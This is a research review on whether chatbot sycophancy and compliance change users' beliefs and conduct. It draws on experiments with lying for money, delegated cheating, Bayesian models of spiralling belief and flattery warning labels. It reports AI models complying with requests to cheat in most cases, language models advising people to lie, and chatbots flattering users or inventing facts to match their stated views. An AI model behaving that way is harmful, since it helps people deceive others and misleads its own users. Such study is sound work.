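Up-leaners' and down-leaners' guesses about what others had chosen moved closer together by 0.112 standard deviations after the ordinary chat. Without adjusting for differences between people and problems, the figure was 0.068, which could be chance. The more sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on these guesses. If people had taken the chatbot's agreement as a sign that most others would do the same, the two groups' guesses should have moved further apart.

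Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chat taught participants something about how others choose. But participants guessed how others choose after making their own choice, and people tend to assume others are like themselves, so their own choices may have shaped their guesses.

Participants didn't want the extra validation either. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that last difference could be due to chance. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people preferred a sycophantic chatbot, but the alternatives were a neutral chatbot and a challenging one, so the two findings are compatible. People may like about as much agreement as ordinary chatbots already give.

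### What the experiment leaves out

The people in this experiment had known about each problem for only a few minutes. They indicated their leaning by clicking a button, had no prior plan, and knew nobody who would suffer if they chose badly. The employee, by contrast, has a motive, a story about unpaid tips, and perhaps some experience of getting away with it. Someone that committed might ignore counterarguments that would sway a person new to the problem, or might be more grateful for support.

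The ordinary chatbot also did more than acquiesce, since 38% of its arguments went against the user's leaning. The comparison with other models suggests that this is typical when people ask for advice on an open decision. It is less typical when they ask for help with a task. A chatbot that returns two neatly worded taxi entries has given no arguments, so it would lack the main thing that seems to have drawn people back from their leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a chatbot that helps without commenting.

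The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) also included a no-AI group. It tested 3,793 British and American adults on four well-known biases, such as sticking with a bad project because of money already spent. Some had no AI, some could click for its advice, some saw the advice automatically, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The results suggest that AI can reduce bias, but how much depends on its design and on the bias. Because the AI gave advice on a scenario, the experiment did not test the effect of an AI agreeing with a user's stated plan.

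### When an AI advises people to lie

Lying for money is closer to the expense claim. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, had 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the result. Each point reported was worth 50 pence, up to £3 for a six, and a randomly chosen tenth of participants received the money. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports should average 3.5 across a large group.

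Before reporting, most participants read a short piece of advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. Some of the advice came from people and some from GPT-J, an early language model the researchers had trained on the human texts. A comparison group read no advice. The table gives the results for people who read AI advice without knowing whether a person or a machine had written it. The last three rows show how they rated, from 0 to 100, reporting a higher number than they rolled.

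| | No advice | AI advice to be honest | AI advice to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reported roll | 3.99 | 4.01 | 4.60 |
| Share reporting a six (16.7% if honest) | 20.7% | 21.9% | 32.4% |
| How appropriate it is | 24.7 | 21.9 | 33.7 |
| How common it is | 66.0 | 62.9 | 75.1 |
| How justifiable it is | 29.4 | 28.7 | 41.4 |

Advice to lie raised the average exaggeration from about 0.5 points above honest reporting to 1.1. Advice to be honest made no detectable difference, even though people without advice lied enough that a reduction was possible. Human-written advice had much the same effects. The asymmetry would make sense if people were already tempted by the money, and so welcomed advice that justified lying for it and ignored advice against it.

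This experiment tested the effect of urging. Participants had not announced a plan to lie, so none of the texts went along with one. The employee's chatbot would be doing the same as GPT-J if it suggested inventing the taxi rides. An assistant that only words the entries does less to suggest the idea, but it is responding to someone who has already had it.

The ratings are valuable because they separate norms that the other experiments on conduct omitted or combined. People who read advice to lie rated lying as more appropriate, more common and more justifiable than people who read no advice. Leib and colleagues treat appropriateness as the injunctive norm and commonness as the descriptive norm. All three shifts fit the middle step of the endorsement hypothesis.

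However, they don't show that the step caused the lying. Participants answered these questions after reporting their roll, so those who had lied may have adjusted their opinions to match, and Leib and colleagues draw no causal conclusion. When the researchers controlled for the ratings, the difference between advice to lie and advice to be honest shrank by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.40 points. Participants' ratings of how common and how justifiable lying was each predicted higher reports, but their ratings of how appropriate it was did not. This is slight evidence against approval driving the effect, although the three ratings probably overlap too much for a regression to separate them cleanly.

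People's sense of responsibility shifted less. Leib and colleagues report in their appendix that people who had read AI advice to lie placed the responsibility at 26 on a scale from 0 (entirely their own) to 100 (entirely the adviser's). People who had read advice to be honest placed it at 24, which was not a detectable difference. People advised to lie also felt no less guilty than people given no advice, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they used the advice as an excuse.

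### A robot that urges, and one that keeps quiet

In *The Robot Made Me Do It*, Hanoch, Arvizzigno and colleagues (2021) compared a robot that urged people on with one that stayed quiet. They had 180 students inflate balloons on a screen. Each key press earned a penny, but students lost the money from any balloon that burst. A third of the students played alone, a third played next to a robot that gave the instructions and then kept quiet, and a third played next to a robot that gave the instructions and then urged them on, for example by asking why they had stopped pumping.

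Students with the encouraging robot pumped their balloons more and burst more of them. Those with the quiet robot behaved about the same as those who played alone. Open encouragement from a machine can therefore increase risk-taking, but its silent presence does not seem to.

The quiet robot is only roughly equivalent to an acquiescing assistant. Nobody told it about a plan, so its silence was not a response to anything and did not meet Walker's conditions for inferring acceptance from silence. With about 60 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

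### Do people follow an AI's advice in their own lives?

Tasks with dice and balloons are poor substitutes for decisions about a job or a marriage. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, in which 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the chatbot's advice.

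That figure is less striking next to the 59.5% of the comparison group who also said they had followed the AI's suggestions. The difference of 16 percentage points is a better guide to how much a personal problem adds. These figures are all self-reported, and some participants may have said yes because it seemed the expected answer. Still, more than 60% reported following the advice even when the action was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

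The trial tested advice-giving, and the researchers did not vary how much the chatbot agreed with people. They had an AI model rate the sycophancy of each conversation, and overall sycophancy was unrelated to whether people followed the advice. In a later, unplanned analysis of its separate components, flattery was linked to following advice, but people who are easy to flatter or who fish for compliments may also follow advice more readily.

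People were slightly more likely to follow surprising advice, the opposite of what we would expect if they followed only advice that confirmed what they already meant to do. This suggests that the chatbot sometimes gave people ideas instead of just approving their own, although here too the researchers had not varied how surprising the advice was.

People may also be selective about an AI's reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that Landes, Francis and Everett, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people seldom adopted moral advice with a bad justification. Their study measured judgements, so it can't show whether people would have acted on the advice.

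### Machines that do the cheating

An assistant can also affect conduct by carrying out a plan. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied people who had a machine report their die rolls. In the first experiment, 597 people earned one cent per point on each of ten rolls. The researchers randomly assigned them to report the rolls themselves or instruct a machine, and also randomized how they gave the instructions.

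| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Telling the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the pattern among them was almost the same.

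The machine never commented on anyone's instructions, so approval in a reply cannot explain these differences. Köbis and colleagues argue that people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat for them without explicitly telling it to. People may also have taken the dial itself as permission to maximise profit, since the researchers had included that setting. Changing the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" gave similar results, but people could have read the same permission into those labels.

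Written instructions are closer to how people use chatbots. In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human agent and a machine agent. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the human and machine agents.

The agents' responses differed far more. When instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Human agents often reported honestly instead, even though it cost them money. In a further experiment, where people could hide earnings from a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, machines complied with about 60% of requests for full cheating. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with only about 25% to 40% of such requests. These models are old, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

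Here the machine's compliance increases cheating even if it changes nobody's mind. If the employee asks a colleague to write up two invented taxi rides, the colleague might refuse, and the claim might never reach the finance department. A chatbot that writes them up removes that obstacle, whether or not the employee takes its help as approval. But the experiments probably overstate how much cheating a refusal would prevent, because the people giving instructions had no chance to respond to one. If the chatbot refused, the employee could write the two entries without help.

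## Does agreement work as approval, as evidence or as an excuse?

When a chatbot's agreement influences users, it may be because they take it as a sign that others would approve, which is the endorsement hypothesis. Agreement could also supply one-sided evidence, make users surer of a view they already hold, or give them an excuse for something they already wanted to do.

A single sentence can work in all four ways. "That seems fair, since you were out of pocket anyway" suggests to the employee that reasonable people wouldn't object to the invented taxi rides. It also contains an argument, may settle a doubt, and provides something to say to an auditor. But the four routes would produce different results under some conditions, so experiments can partly separate them.

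| Route | Perceived norms | Content of the reply | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Users come to expect less disapproval from others | A bare "that seems fair" works about as well as a list of reasons | Makes no difference |
| Evidence | Shift only if the reply contains claims about what others do or think | The more one-sided the facts and arguments, the larger the effect | Makes no difference |
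| Confidence | Stay the same | Praise is enough, and users become surer without changing their view | Makes no difference |
| Excuse | Need not change, since users can expect disapproval and go ahead anyway | Any usable reason works, or any way to share the blame | Works only if the user gains from an act that feels wrong |

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show how one-sided examples can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Their starting point is Bayes' rule:

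p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Here h is a hypothesis and d is a new example. p(h) is how probable the user thought the hypothesis was beforehand, and p(d | h) is how probable the example would be if the hypothesis were true. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the user multiplies the two probabilities for every hypothesis, then scales the results to add up to 1.

An unbiased chatbot draws its examples from the world, while a sycophantic one draws them from p(d | h*), the distribution of examples expected if h*, the hypothesis the user has just stated, were true. The user applies Bayes' rule correctly in both cases but assumes that the examples come from the world. With a sycophantic chatbot, the user therefore counts examples picked to fit the hypothesis as independent support for it.

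Suppose the employee thinks the finance department is equally likely to be lax or strict. A lax department lets 80% of small claims through without a query, and a strict one lets 40% through. The department is in fact strict, but the employee guesses that it is lax and asks a chatbot for ten examples of how such claims turn out. Each claim that went through doubles the odds that the department is lax (0.8/0.4), and each query divides them by three (0.2/0.6).

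| | Chatbot draws examples from the real department | Chatbot draws examples from the employee's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ten examples | 4 went through, 6 drew a query | 8 went through, 2 drew a query |
| Odds that the department is lax | 2⁴ × (1/3)⁶ = 0.02 | 2⁸ × (1/3)² = 28 |
| Employee's belief that it is lax | 2% | 97% |

Batista and Griffiths also prove that users learn nothing on average from such a chatbot if they state each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it. The examples they receive then match, overall, what they already expected, so their average belief doesn't change. In the invented case, one example moves people who guessed "lax" to 58% on average and people who guessed "strict" to 42%. The average is still 50%, but the two groups are further apart and each feels better informed.

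They tested the idea with 557 people and a variant of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Most people's guesses in this kind of puzzle are too narrow, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and received another sequence from a chatbot running on GPT-5.1. The sequences from the first three chatbots in the table all obeyed the true rule.

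| Chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no instructions about which sequences to give | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the default model therefore found the rule about as rarely as people whose model was instructed to confirm their guesses, and a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences. More people dropped out of the random group, but even if all the dropouts had failed, about 25% of that group would have found the rule. The smaller differences are less certain. For instance, the difference between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance.

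Confidence rose only slightly under the default model (0.24 standard deviations), and the losses are more striking. To lose 57 points on average, people must have started out fairly confident. Confirming examples mostly preserved confidence that less selective examples sharply reduced. The experiments on quarrels similarly left it unclear whether approval had raised people's certainty or disapproval had lowered it.

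A fifth chatbot was told to validate people enthusiastically but not which sequences to give. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, so praise did not obviously lower the success rate below the default chatbot's. The puzzle involves neither other people's approval nor profit, which makes it good evidence that people can treat agreement as evidence. It is weaker evidence about expense claims, where people have more at stake.

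### Can a user who expects flattery still be misled?

Someone who knew that a chatbot picked its examples to please could simply discount them, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest regular users do.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, examined how far such discounting protects people. Their study, from February 2026, is a simulation with no human participants. A simulated user wonders about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. In each of 100 rounds:

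1. The user states an opinion, choosing each side as often as they currently believe it.
2. Two relevant facts turn up, each with a 60% chance of favouring the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one. An impartial reply picks a fact at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim best supports the stated opinion, even if it has to invent one.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

The researchers counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became 99% sure of the false answer. Each message multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5, so a spiral takes twelve more misleading messages than accurate ones. The chance of a spiral is below 1% with an impartial chatbot, but it rises to 50% with one that is always sycophantic, because the opinion the user happens to state first decides where they end up. In 10,000 simulated conversations per setting, even a chatbot that was sycophantic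 in only one reply in ten produced detectably more spirals than an impartial one.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent anything reduced the spirals but did not end them. Each of the two facts has a 60% chance of favouring the truth, so there is a 64% chance that at least one favours the falsehood (1 − 0.6²). A sycophantic chatbot can therefore usually cite a true fact in support of the falsehood.

The researchers then simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated from its replies how often it was. These users spiralled much less, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery became obvious and they stopped trusting the replies. Informed users had more trouble with a chatbot that selectively presented true facts than with one that made things up, probably because selection is harder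 to detect.

This result doesn't contradict Conlon and Schwardmann, who measured average choices after chats of about three minutes. Discounting can work on average while a minority of long conversations go badly wrong. But the simulated users learn about the question only from the chatbot, and the researchers chose settings that seemed plausible, so the model can show that a spiral doesn't require a foolish user but not how common spirals are.

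### Facts or validation?

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested separately how facts and validation affect real political opinions, using three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the groups in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o about gun control. The chatbot was either unmodified, told to validate their views or told to challenge them, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5, and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

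*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes more extreme by 2.68 percentage points and raised certainty by 4.04. The challenging chatbot made attitudes less extreme by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These shifts are modest, but they followed a single short conversation.

The unmodified model did not significantly increase extremity, which the researchers had not expected. But ordinary GPT-5.1 did reinforce people's guesses in the number puzzle, so chatbots' default behaviour seems to depend on the task. A model that has to supply examples for a stated guess may simply continue the pattern, whereas on gun control it can present two well-known sides.

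The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, gave half of the validating and challenging chatbots facts to use and told the other half not to use any. People ended up more extreme after talking to the validating chatbot than the challenging one when the chatbots used facts, but there was no detectable difference without facts. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the chat.

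That experiment directly compared evidence with approval, and the result favored evidence. The topic made an effect of approval somewhat less likely, though, because people already know that Americans disagree about guns, and a friendly chatbot reveals little about what others would accept. Zitek and Hebl's work on prejudice suggests that one person's approval matters most when people are unsure what others think. With perhaps 240 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small effect of validation.

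*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) studied attitudes towards ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. Fewer people have firm opinions on this subject. The experiment varied whether the AI's information favoured or opposed the system, and whether its tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. Biased information strongly affected attitudes, and tone had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both. So validation may have some influence on people who haven't made up their minds.

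Conlon and Schwardmann's data on choices support the same conclusion. The share of supporting arguments was a better predictor than outright agreement of how far apart people's choices ended up, and flattery was the weakest predictor. Choices also converged more when the chatbot stated more objective facts. The researchers found no sign that flattery made criticism easier to accept. These are correlations, and counting arguments may be easier for an AI rater than judging how much a reply agrees. But an experiment on political attitudes and a separate one on choices, many of them for money, both favour the view that agreement works as evidence, and together they support it better than either does alone.

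Confidence has less support as a separate route. Certainty rose in several experiments, but Rathje and colleagues trace this to the same one-sided facts that made attitudes more extreme. Their validating chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect over three weeks when they compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. The best evidence for this route is Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that extra sycophancy made people surer of their leaning without making their choices more extreme than with no chat, although the chatbot had also given them extra arguments.

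### Excuses and moral credentials

The idea that agreement works as an excuse comes from research on justified dishonesty. According to Leib and colleagues' summary of earlier work, people who could profit by breaking a rule tend to do so if they can justify it. Advice can provide that justification, and it lets people share responsibility with the adviser and still think of themselves as honest. The employee might know what the finance department would say about the taxi rides and still welcome the remark about being out of pocket.

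The die-rolling experiment by Leib and colleagues partly fits this. Only the advice to lie, which paid more to follow, changed what people reported, and people who found lying more justifiable reported higher rolls. Sharing the blame seems to have mattered less. People assigned the adviser some responsibility but kept most of it themselves, and those who assigned the adviser more did not report detectably higher rolls.

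Other results fit the excuse explanation less well. In Conlon and Schwardmann's moral problems, extra validation seemed to make generous people more generous without making selfish people more selfish, which is the opposite of what an excuse should do. Excuses also can't explain the results from the number puzzle or the political conversations, because participants had nothing to gain from a wrong answer or an extreme opinion.

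Praise for someone's character could also free them to behave worse. Psychologists call a record of good conduct that has this effect a moral credential. For example, people who have shown that they aren't prejudiced may worry less that a doubtful choice will look like prejudice. The idea goes back to experiments by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller in 2001. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe and partly repeat those experiments in *Licensing via Credentials*.

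In Monin and Miller's first study, some participants judged blatantly sexist statements, which gave them an easy chance to disagree, while others judged milder ones. Men who had judged the blatant statements were then 0.87 standard deviations more willing to say that a job in the cement business suited a man better. Women showed almost no effect. A later multi-site replication found an effect of only 0.14, for both sexes.

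In the second study, participants first picked the best of five job applicants. For some, the outstanding applicant was a woman or a Black man, so choosing on merit also gave them a credential. Those participants then expressed stronger preferences for men or white people in another hiring scenario. Xiao and colleagues repeated this with 932 Americans, using a method they had committed to before collecting data. The effect was close to zero for race (0.02 to 0.08 standard deviations, depending on which participants they included) and clearly reversed for gender.

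The wider literature on moral licensing, in which good deeds are followed by worse ones, has similar problems. Pooled estimates ran from 0.18 to 0.32 standard deviations before correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and fell to 0.18 or to about zero afterward, depending on the method. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the mixed record. It pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 people and, after correction, found a medium effect (0.51) when someone was watching and none (−0.01) when nobody was. If that is right, credentials work by protecting people's reputation, not their self-image. However, the comparison is between different studies, which also varied in other ways.

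This is a weak basis for predictions about chatbots. Participants in these experiments earned their credentials by doing something, while the employee only receives a compliment when a chatbot calls them an honest person. The employee is also alone, and licensing research gives little reason to expect private praise to have much effect. A user who thinks of the chatbot as an audience, though, might respond as people do when someone is watching.

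### Has anyone measured approval?

Of the four routes, only approval requires injunctive norms to change, so the most direct test would be to ask users what others would think of their plan after a chatbot has gone along with it. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest is by Leib and colleagues, who found that people who read advice to lie rated lying as more appropriate, but the advice urged them to do something they had not proposed.

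In the pilot study *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2025) asked 29 people about injunctive norms after a chat in which five AI agents argued for donating to Save the Children. Some participants met agents who resembled them in ethnicity, gender, age and occupation, and others met agents unlike them. Those with similar agents perceived stronger injunctive norms in favour of giving (6.50 against 5.35). Their average donation rose from $0.23 to $1.04, compared with $0.16 to $0.38 in the other group. Donating cost participants money, so they weren't looking for an excuse to be selfish.

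Still, the agents urged participants to donate rather than agreeing with them, and there was no comparison group without agents. The norm questions were also about the group of agents, so participants who had just heard five agents recommend donating may have just reported what they heard, without changing their minds about what people in general approve of.

*Tailored to you* measured a different norm, whether it is acceptable to turn to chatbots at all. After the study, participants were more accepting of people seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots than before. Participants were not asked what others would think of a plan the chatbot had supported.

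The best support for the approval route comes from the robot experiments. The robot's question, "left or right?", contained no argument or praise, yet people rated knocking over a computer as more permissible. One-sided arguments can't explain that result, although people may have inferred a fact from the question, such as that the computers were worthless. Acquiescence most often comes without reasons, as when an assistant writes two neatly worded taxi entries for an employee. The evidence route, which has the strongest support of the three, predicts that such help won't change what the employee thinks is acceptable. If it does, it probably works as approval or as an excuse, and researchers have barely tested either with a chatbot that simply does what the user asks.

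## Does approval weigh less when people know it comes from a machine?

A chatbot isn't one of the colleagues whose opinion the employee has to live with, so its "that seems fair" might count for nothing. Leib and colleagues drew three competing predictions from earlier research before running their die-rolling experiment:

- A machine's advice carries less weight than a person's. People are reluctant to use algorithms for ethical decisions, and social norms come from human behaviour, so a human adviser is a better guide to them.
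- A machine's advice carries more weight. A language model learns from a vast number of people's writing, so its reply may seem closer to a poll than one person's opinion does.
- Both carry the same weight. Someone looking for an excuse can use either, since people share blame with AI systems as well as with each other.

To test these predictions, they told some participants whether a person or an AI had written the advice. Those with AI advice also learned that the algorithm had trained on more than 500 million pages of text, which made this a fair test of the second prediction. Knowing the source made no detectable difference. After AI advice to lie, the average reported roll was 4.61 among people who knew the source and 4.59 among people who didn't (a difference of 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.29). Human advice also had about the same effect whether or not people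 knew its source.

Equal weight for human and AI advice fits the third prediction but doesn't prove it. Reasons to give a machine less weight and reasons to give it more could have cancelled out, or people may have responded to the arguments in the advice without caring who made them. The result for injunctive norms is also imprecise. People who knew the source rated lying as more appropriate after advice to lie than after advice to be honest, by about 8 points, but that shift could plausibly differ by as much as 13 points between human and AI advice.

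### Computers that flatter

The "computers as social actors" theory holds that people apply social rules to computers even though they know they are dealing with machines. In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) counted 35 studies supporting the broader idea that people respond to media as they do to real people and places.

Johnson and Gardner (2005), in *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*, describe the usual method. Researchers take an experiment on how people treat each other, repeat it with a computer in place of one person, and check whether the finding still holds. For example, people tend to think someone who criticises others is smarter than someone who praises others, and they judge computers the same way.

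Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, applied this method to flattery. They had 41 people work with a computer on a cooperative task. Some received praise presented as sincere, some received praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and some received generic feedback. The people who received the unrelated praise felt better, thought they had performed better, and rated the interaction and the computer more highly than the generic-feedback group did. Their responses resembled those of people who received the sincere praise.

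However, with about 14 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more, so it is weak evidence that sincere and empty praise work equally well.

Later experiments had mixed results. Johnson and Gardner summarise a 2004 experiment they ran with a colleague, in which only experienced computer users responded to a computer's flattery as people respond to human flattery. Most people in an informal survey had expected the opposite. In Eun-Ju Lee's *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes* (2008), people played a trivia game with a computer that they knew might be wrong. Flattery improved impressions of the computer only among women, and only when the computer used text with a cartoon character instead of synthetic speech. Flattery also made people more suspicious of the computer's feedback and less likely to follow its suggestions.

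More recently, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reported that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer treat computers as social actors, while those aged 43 to 51 still do. An effect that appears in a different subgroup each time may depend on many conditions, or some of the subgroup results may be due to chance.

In Lee's experiment, flattery increased liking but reduced influence, so liking shouldn't be treated as influence. Making a computer part of the group doesn't necessarily increase its influence either. In Johnson and Gardner's experiment with 60 students, experienced users who had the computer as a teammate followed its suggestions less than those who did not. Earlier experiments by Nass and colleagues found the opposite.

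### Flattery that people see through

In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested how people respond to obviously insincere flattery from a shop. In one study described by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where they did the research, 55 students received a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. The researchers measured the students' instant reactions to the store and their considered opinions, then asked about their attitudes and buying intentions again three days later.

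Jackson explains in *In an Age of Authenticity, Does Insincere Flattery Fit?* that people discounted the compliments when they had time to think, but their first, favourable reaction persisted alongside the more sceptical opinion. The first reaction had the greater influence on what followed, according to the study's abstract, which appears in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*.

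If the same happens with chatbots, the employee could dismiss "smart way to get back what they owe you" as flattery and still feel warmly towards the chatbot. But Chan and Sengupta measured attitudes to the flatterer. You can like a shop that calls you stylish without believing that you are stylish, let alone that others would approve of what you plan to do.

### The same words under two labels

Study 2b by Cheng and colleagues tested whether the source of approval for a user's conduct matters. It reused the imagined quarrels from their first experiment on people, with 801 participants reading either an approving or a disapproving reply. The researchers told half of them that a person had written the reply and half that an AI had, although AI had generated all the replies and the wording was the same under both labels.

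The table gives differences in points on the study's rating scales, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Approving rather than disapproving reply | "Human" rather than "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | Not detectable |
| Repair intention | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | Not detectable |
| Quality of the reply | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.99) |
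| Trust in the source's competence | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.56 (0.22 to 0.90) |
| Trust in the source's integrity | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +1.09 (0.71 to 1.47) |
| Willingness to ask again | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.67 (0.26 to 1.08) |

People had less trust in replies presented as AI-written, especially in the source's integrity, but these replies changed their judgements by about as much as other replies did. Cheng and colleagues conclude that disclosing AI authorship does not make a message less persuasive.

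However, the study would probably have missed the difference if people gave a machine's approval a quarter less weight than a person's. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the label had to change approval's effect on feeling right by about two-thirds of a point, or more than 40%, for the study to detect it reliably. Still, the results make it unlikely that a machine's approval counts for nothing.

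Approval had a stronger effect on people who considered its source more objective. The extra effect was 0.72 for feeling in the right and −0.52 for repair intention. This fits the second of the three predictions, since a machine that seems impartial might be a better guide to what most people think. But Cheng and colleagues measured perceived objectivity and did not vary it, so people may have called the source objective because they had already accepted its verdict.

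Tone may affect whether agreement seems genuine. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2026), 224 Americans discussed self-driving cars with a version of GPT-4o that either adopted their opinion or stayed balanced, and either praised them or kept a neutral tone. On a seven-point scale of authenticity, the chatbot that praised people scored 3.55 when it adopted their opinion and 4.03 when it stayed balanced. With a neutral tone, it scored 4.09 when it adopted their opinion and 3.71 when it stayed balanced.

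The reversal is only just statistically significant, and by a rough calculation neither gap is clear on its own. If the pattern holds, users may be better at noticing flattery than a chatbot that calmly takes their side.

### A warning above the chat

A user can know that a reply comes from an AI without knowing that the AI tends to agree with everyone. Knowing about this tendency should matter more, because approval that the AI would give to any plan is no evidence that a particular plan is good.

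*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested whether people discount approval once they know it comes from a machine. The analysis covered 2,610 people who talked to the approving chatbot from the *Science* experiments about a real quarrel. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first identified the chatbot as AI, the second added that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third also warned of harm to relationships and well-being.

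The table shows the difference between each banner and no label, in standard deviations. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals for the two outcomes about the user's own quarrel.

| Outcome | AI label | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's integrity | Not detectable | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | Not detectable | −0.11 | −0.11 |
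| Perceived objectivity | Not detectable | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Willingness to use it again | Not detectable | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Repair intention | +0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | +0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The plain AI label probably did little because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The warnings made people trust the chatbot less but did not reliably change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, possibly because people still felt just as understood and cared for. This resembles Chan and Sengupta's result, in which people still reacted warmly despite holding a sceptical opinion. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters others but doubt that it is flattering them.

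The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and the feeling of being in the right by nearly as much, 0.08 or 0.09, though only the first effect is statistically significant.

The researchers also decided in advance that an improvement of less than 0.15 would be too small to matter. For feeling in the right, the intervals for both warnings extend beyond that limit, so a useful reduction is still possible. In the earlier live chats, the approving and disapproving chatbots differed by about 0.63 standard deviations on this measure, so even a reduction of 0.20 would be less than a third of that gap. If approval caused most of that gap, the warnings almost certainly don't remove most of its influence. But this experiment had no neutral chatbot, so it couldn't measure how much influence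 there was to remove.

### Or does a machine simply not judge?

If people behave worse after talking to a machine, it may be because they feel freer with nobody there to think badly of them, rather than because they take its reply as approval. The employee might tell a chatbot about the invented taxi rides for the same reason people write things in a diary.

The main evidence comes from *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, 2022). In its first experiment, 468 students in Zurich tossed a coin ten times at home and earned two Swiss francs for each toss they reported as a success. Some reported to a person over Skype, by voice or in writing. Others used an online form or an automated phone line with recordings of the experimenters' voices. Nobody could check the tosses, and everyone knew there would be no follow-up questions.

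Honest reports should average 50% successes. If nobody cheats to their own disadvantage, people report all their real successes correctly and a fraction *m* of their failures as successes. The share of reported successes is then p = 0.5 + 0.5m, so the cheating rate is m = 2p − 1.

| How students reported | Reported successes (95% confidence interval) | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Voice call with a person, 2013 | 53.5% (50.0 to 57.0) | 7.0% |
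| Written chat with a person, 2013 | 55.9% (52.3 to 59.5) | 11.8% |
| Online form, 2013 | 62.0% (58.0 to 65.9) | 24.0% |
| Voice call with a person, 2014 | 54.0% (50.6 to 57.5) | 8.0% |
| Recorded voice, 2014 | 60.1% (55.5 to 64.7) | 20.2% |
| Online form, 2014 | 61.3% (56.7 to 65.9) | 22.6% |

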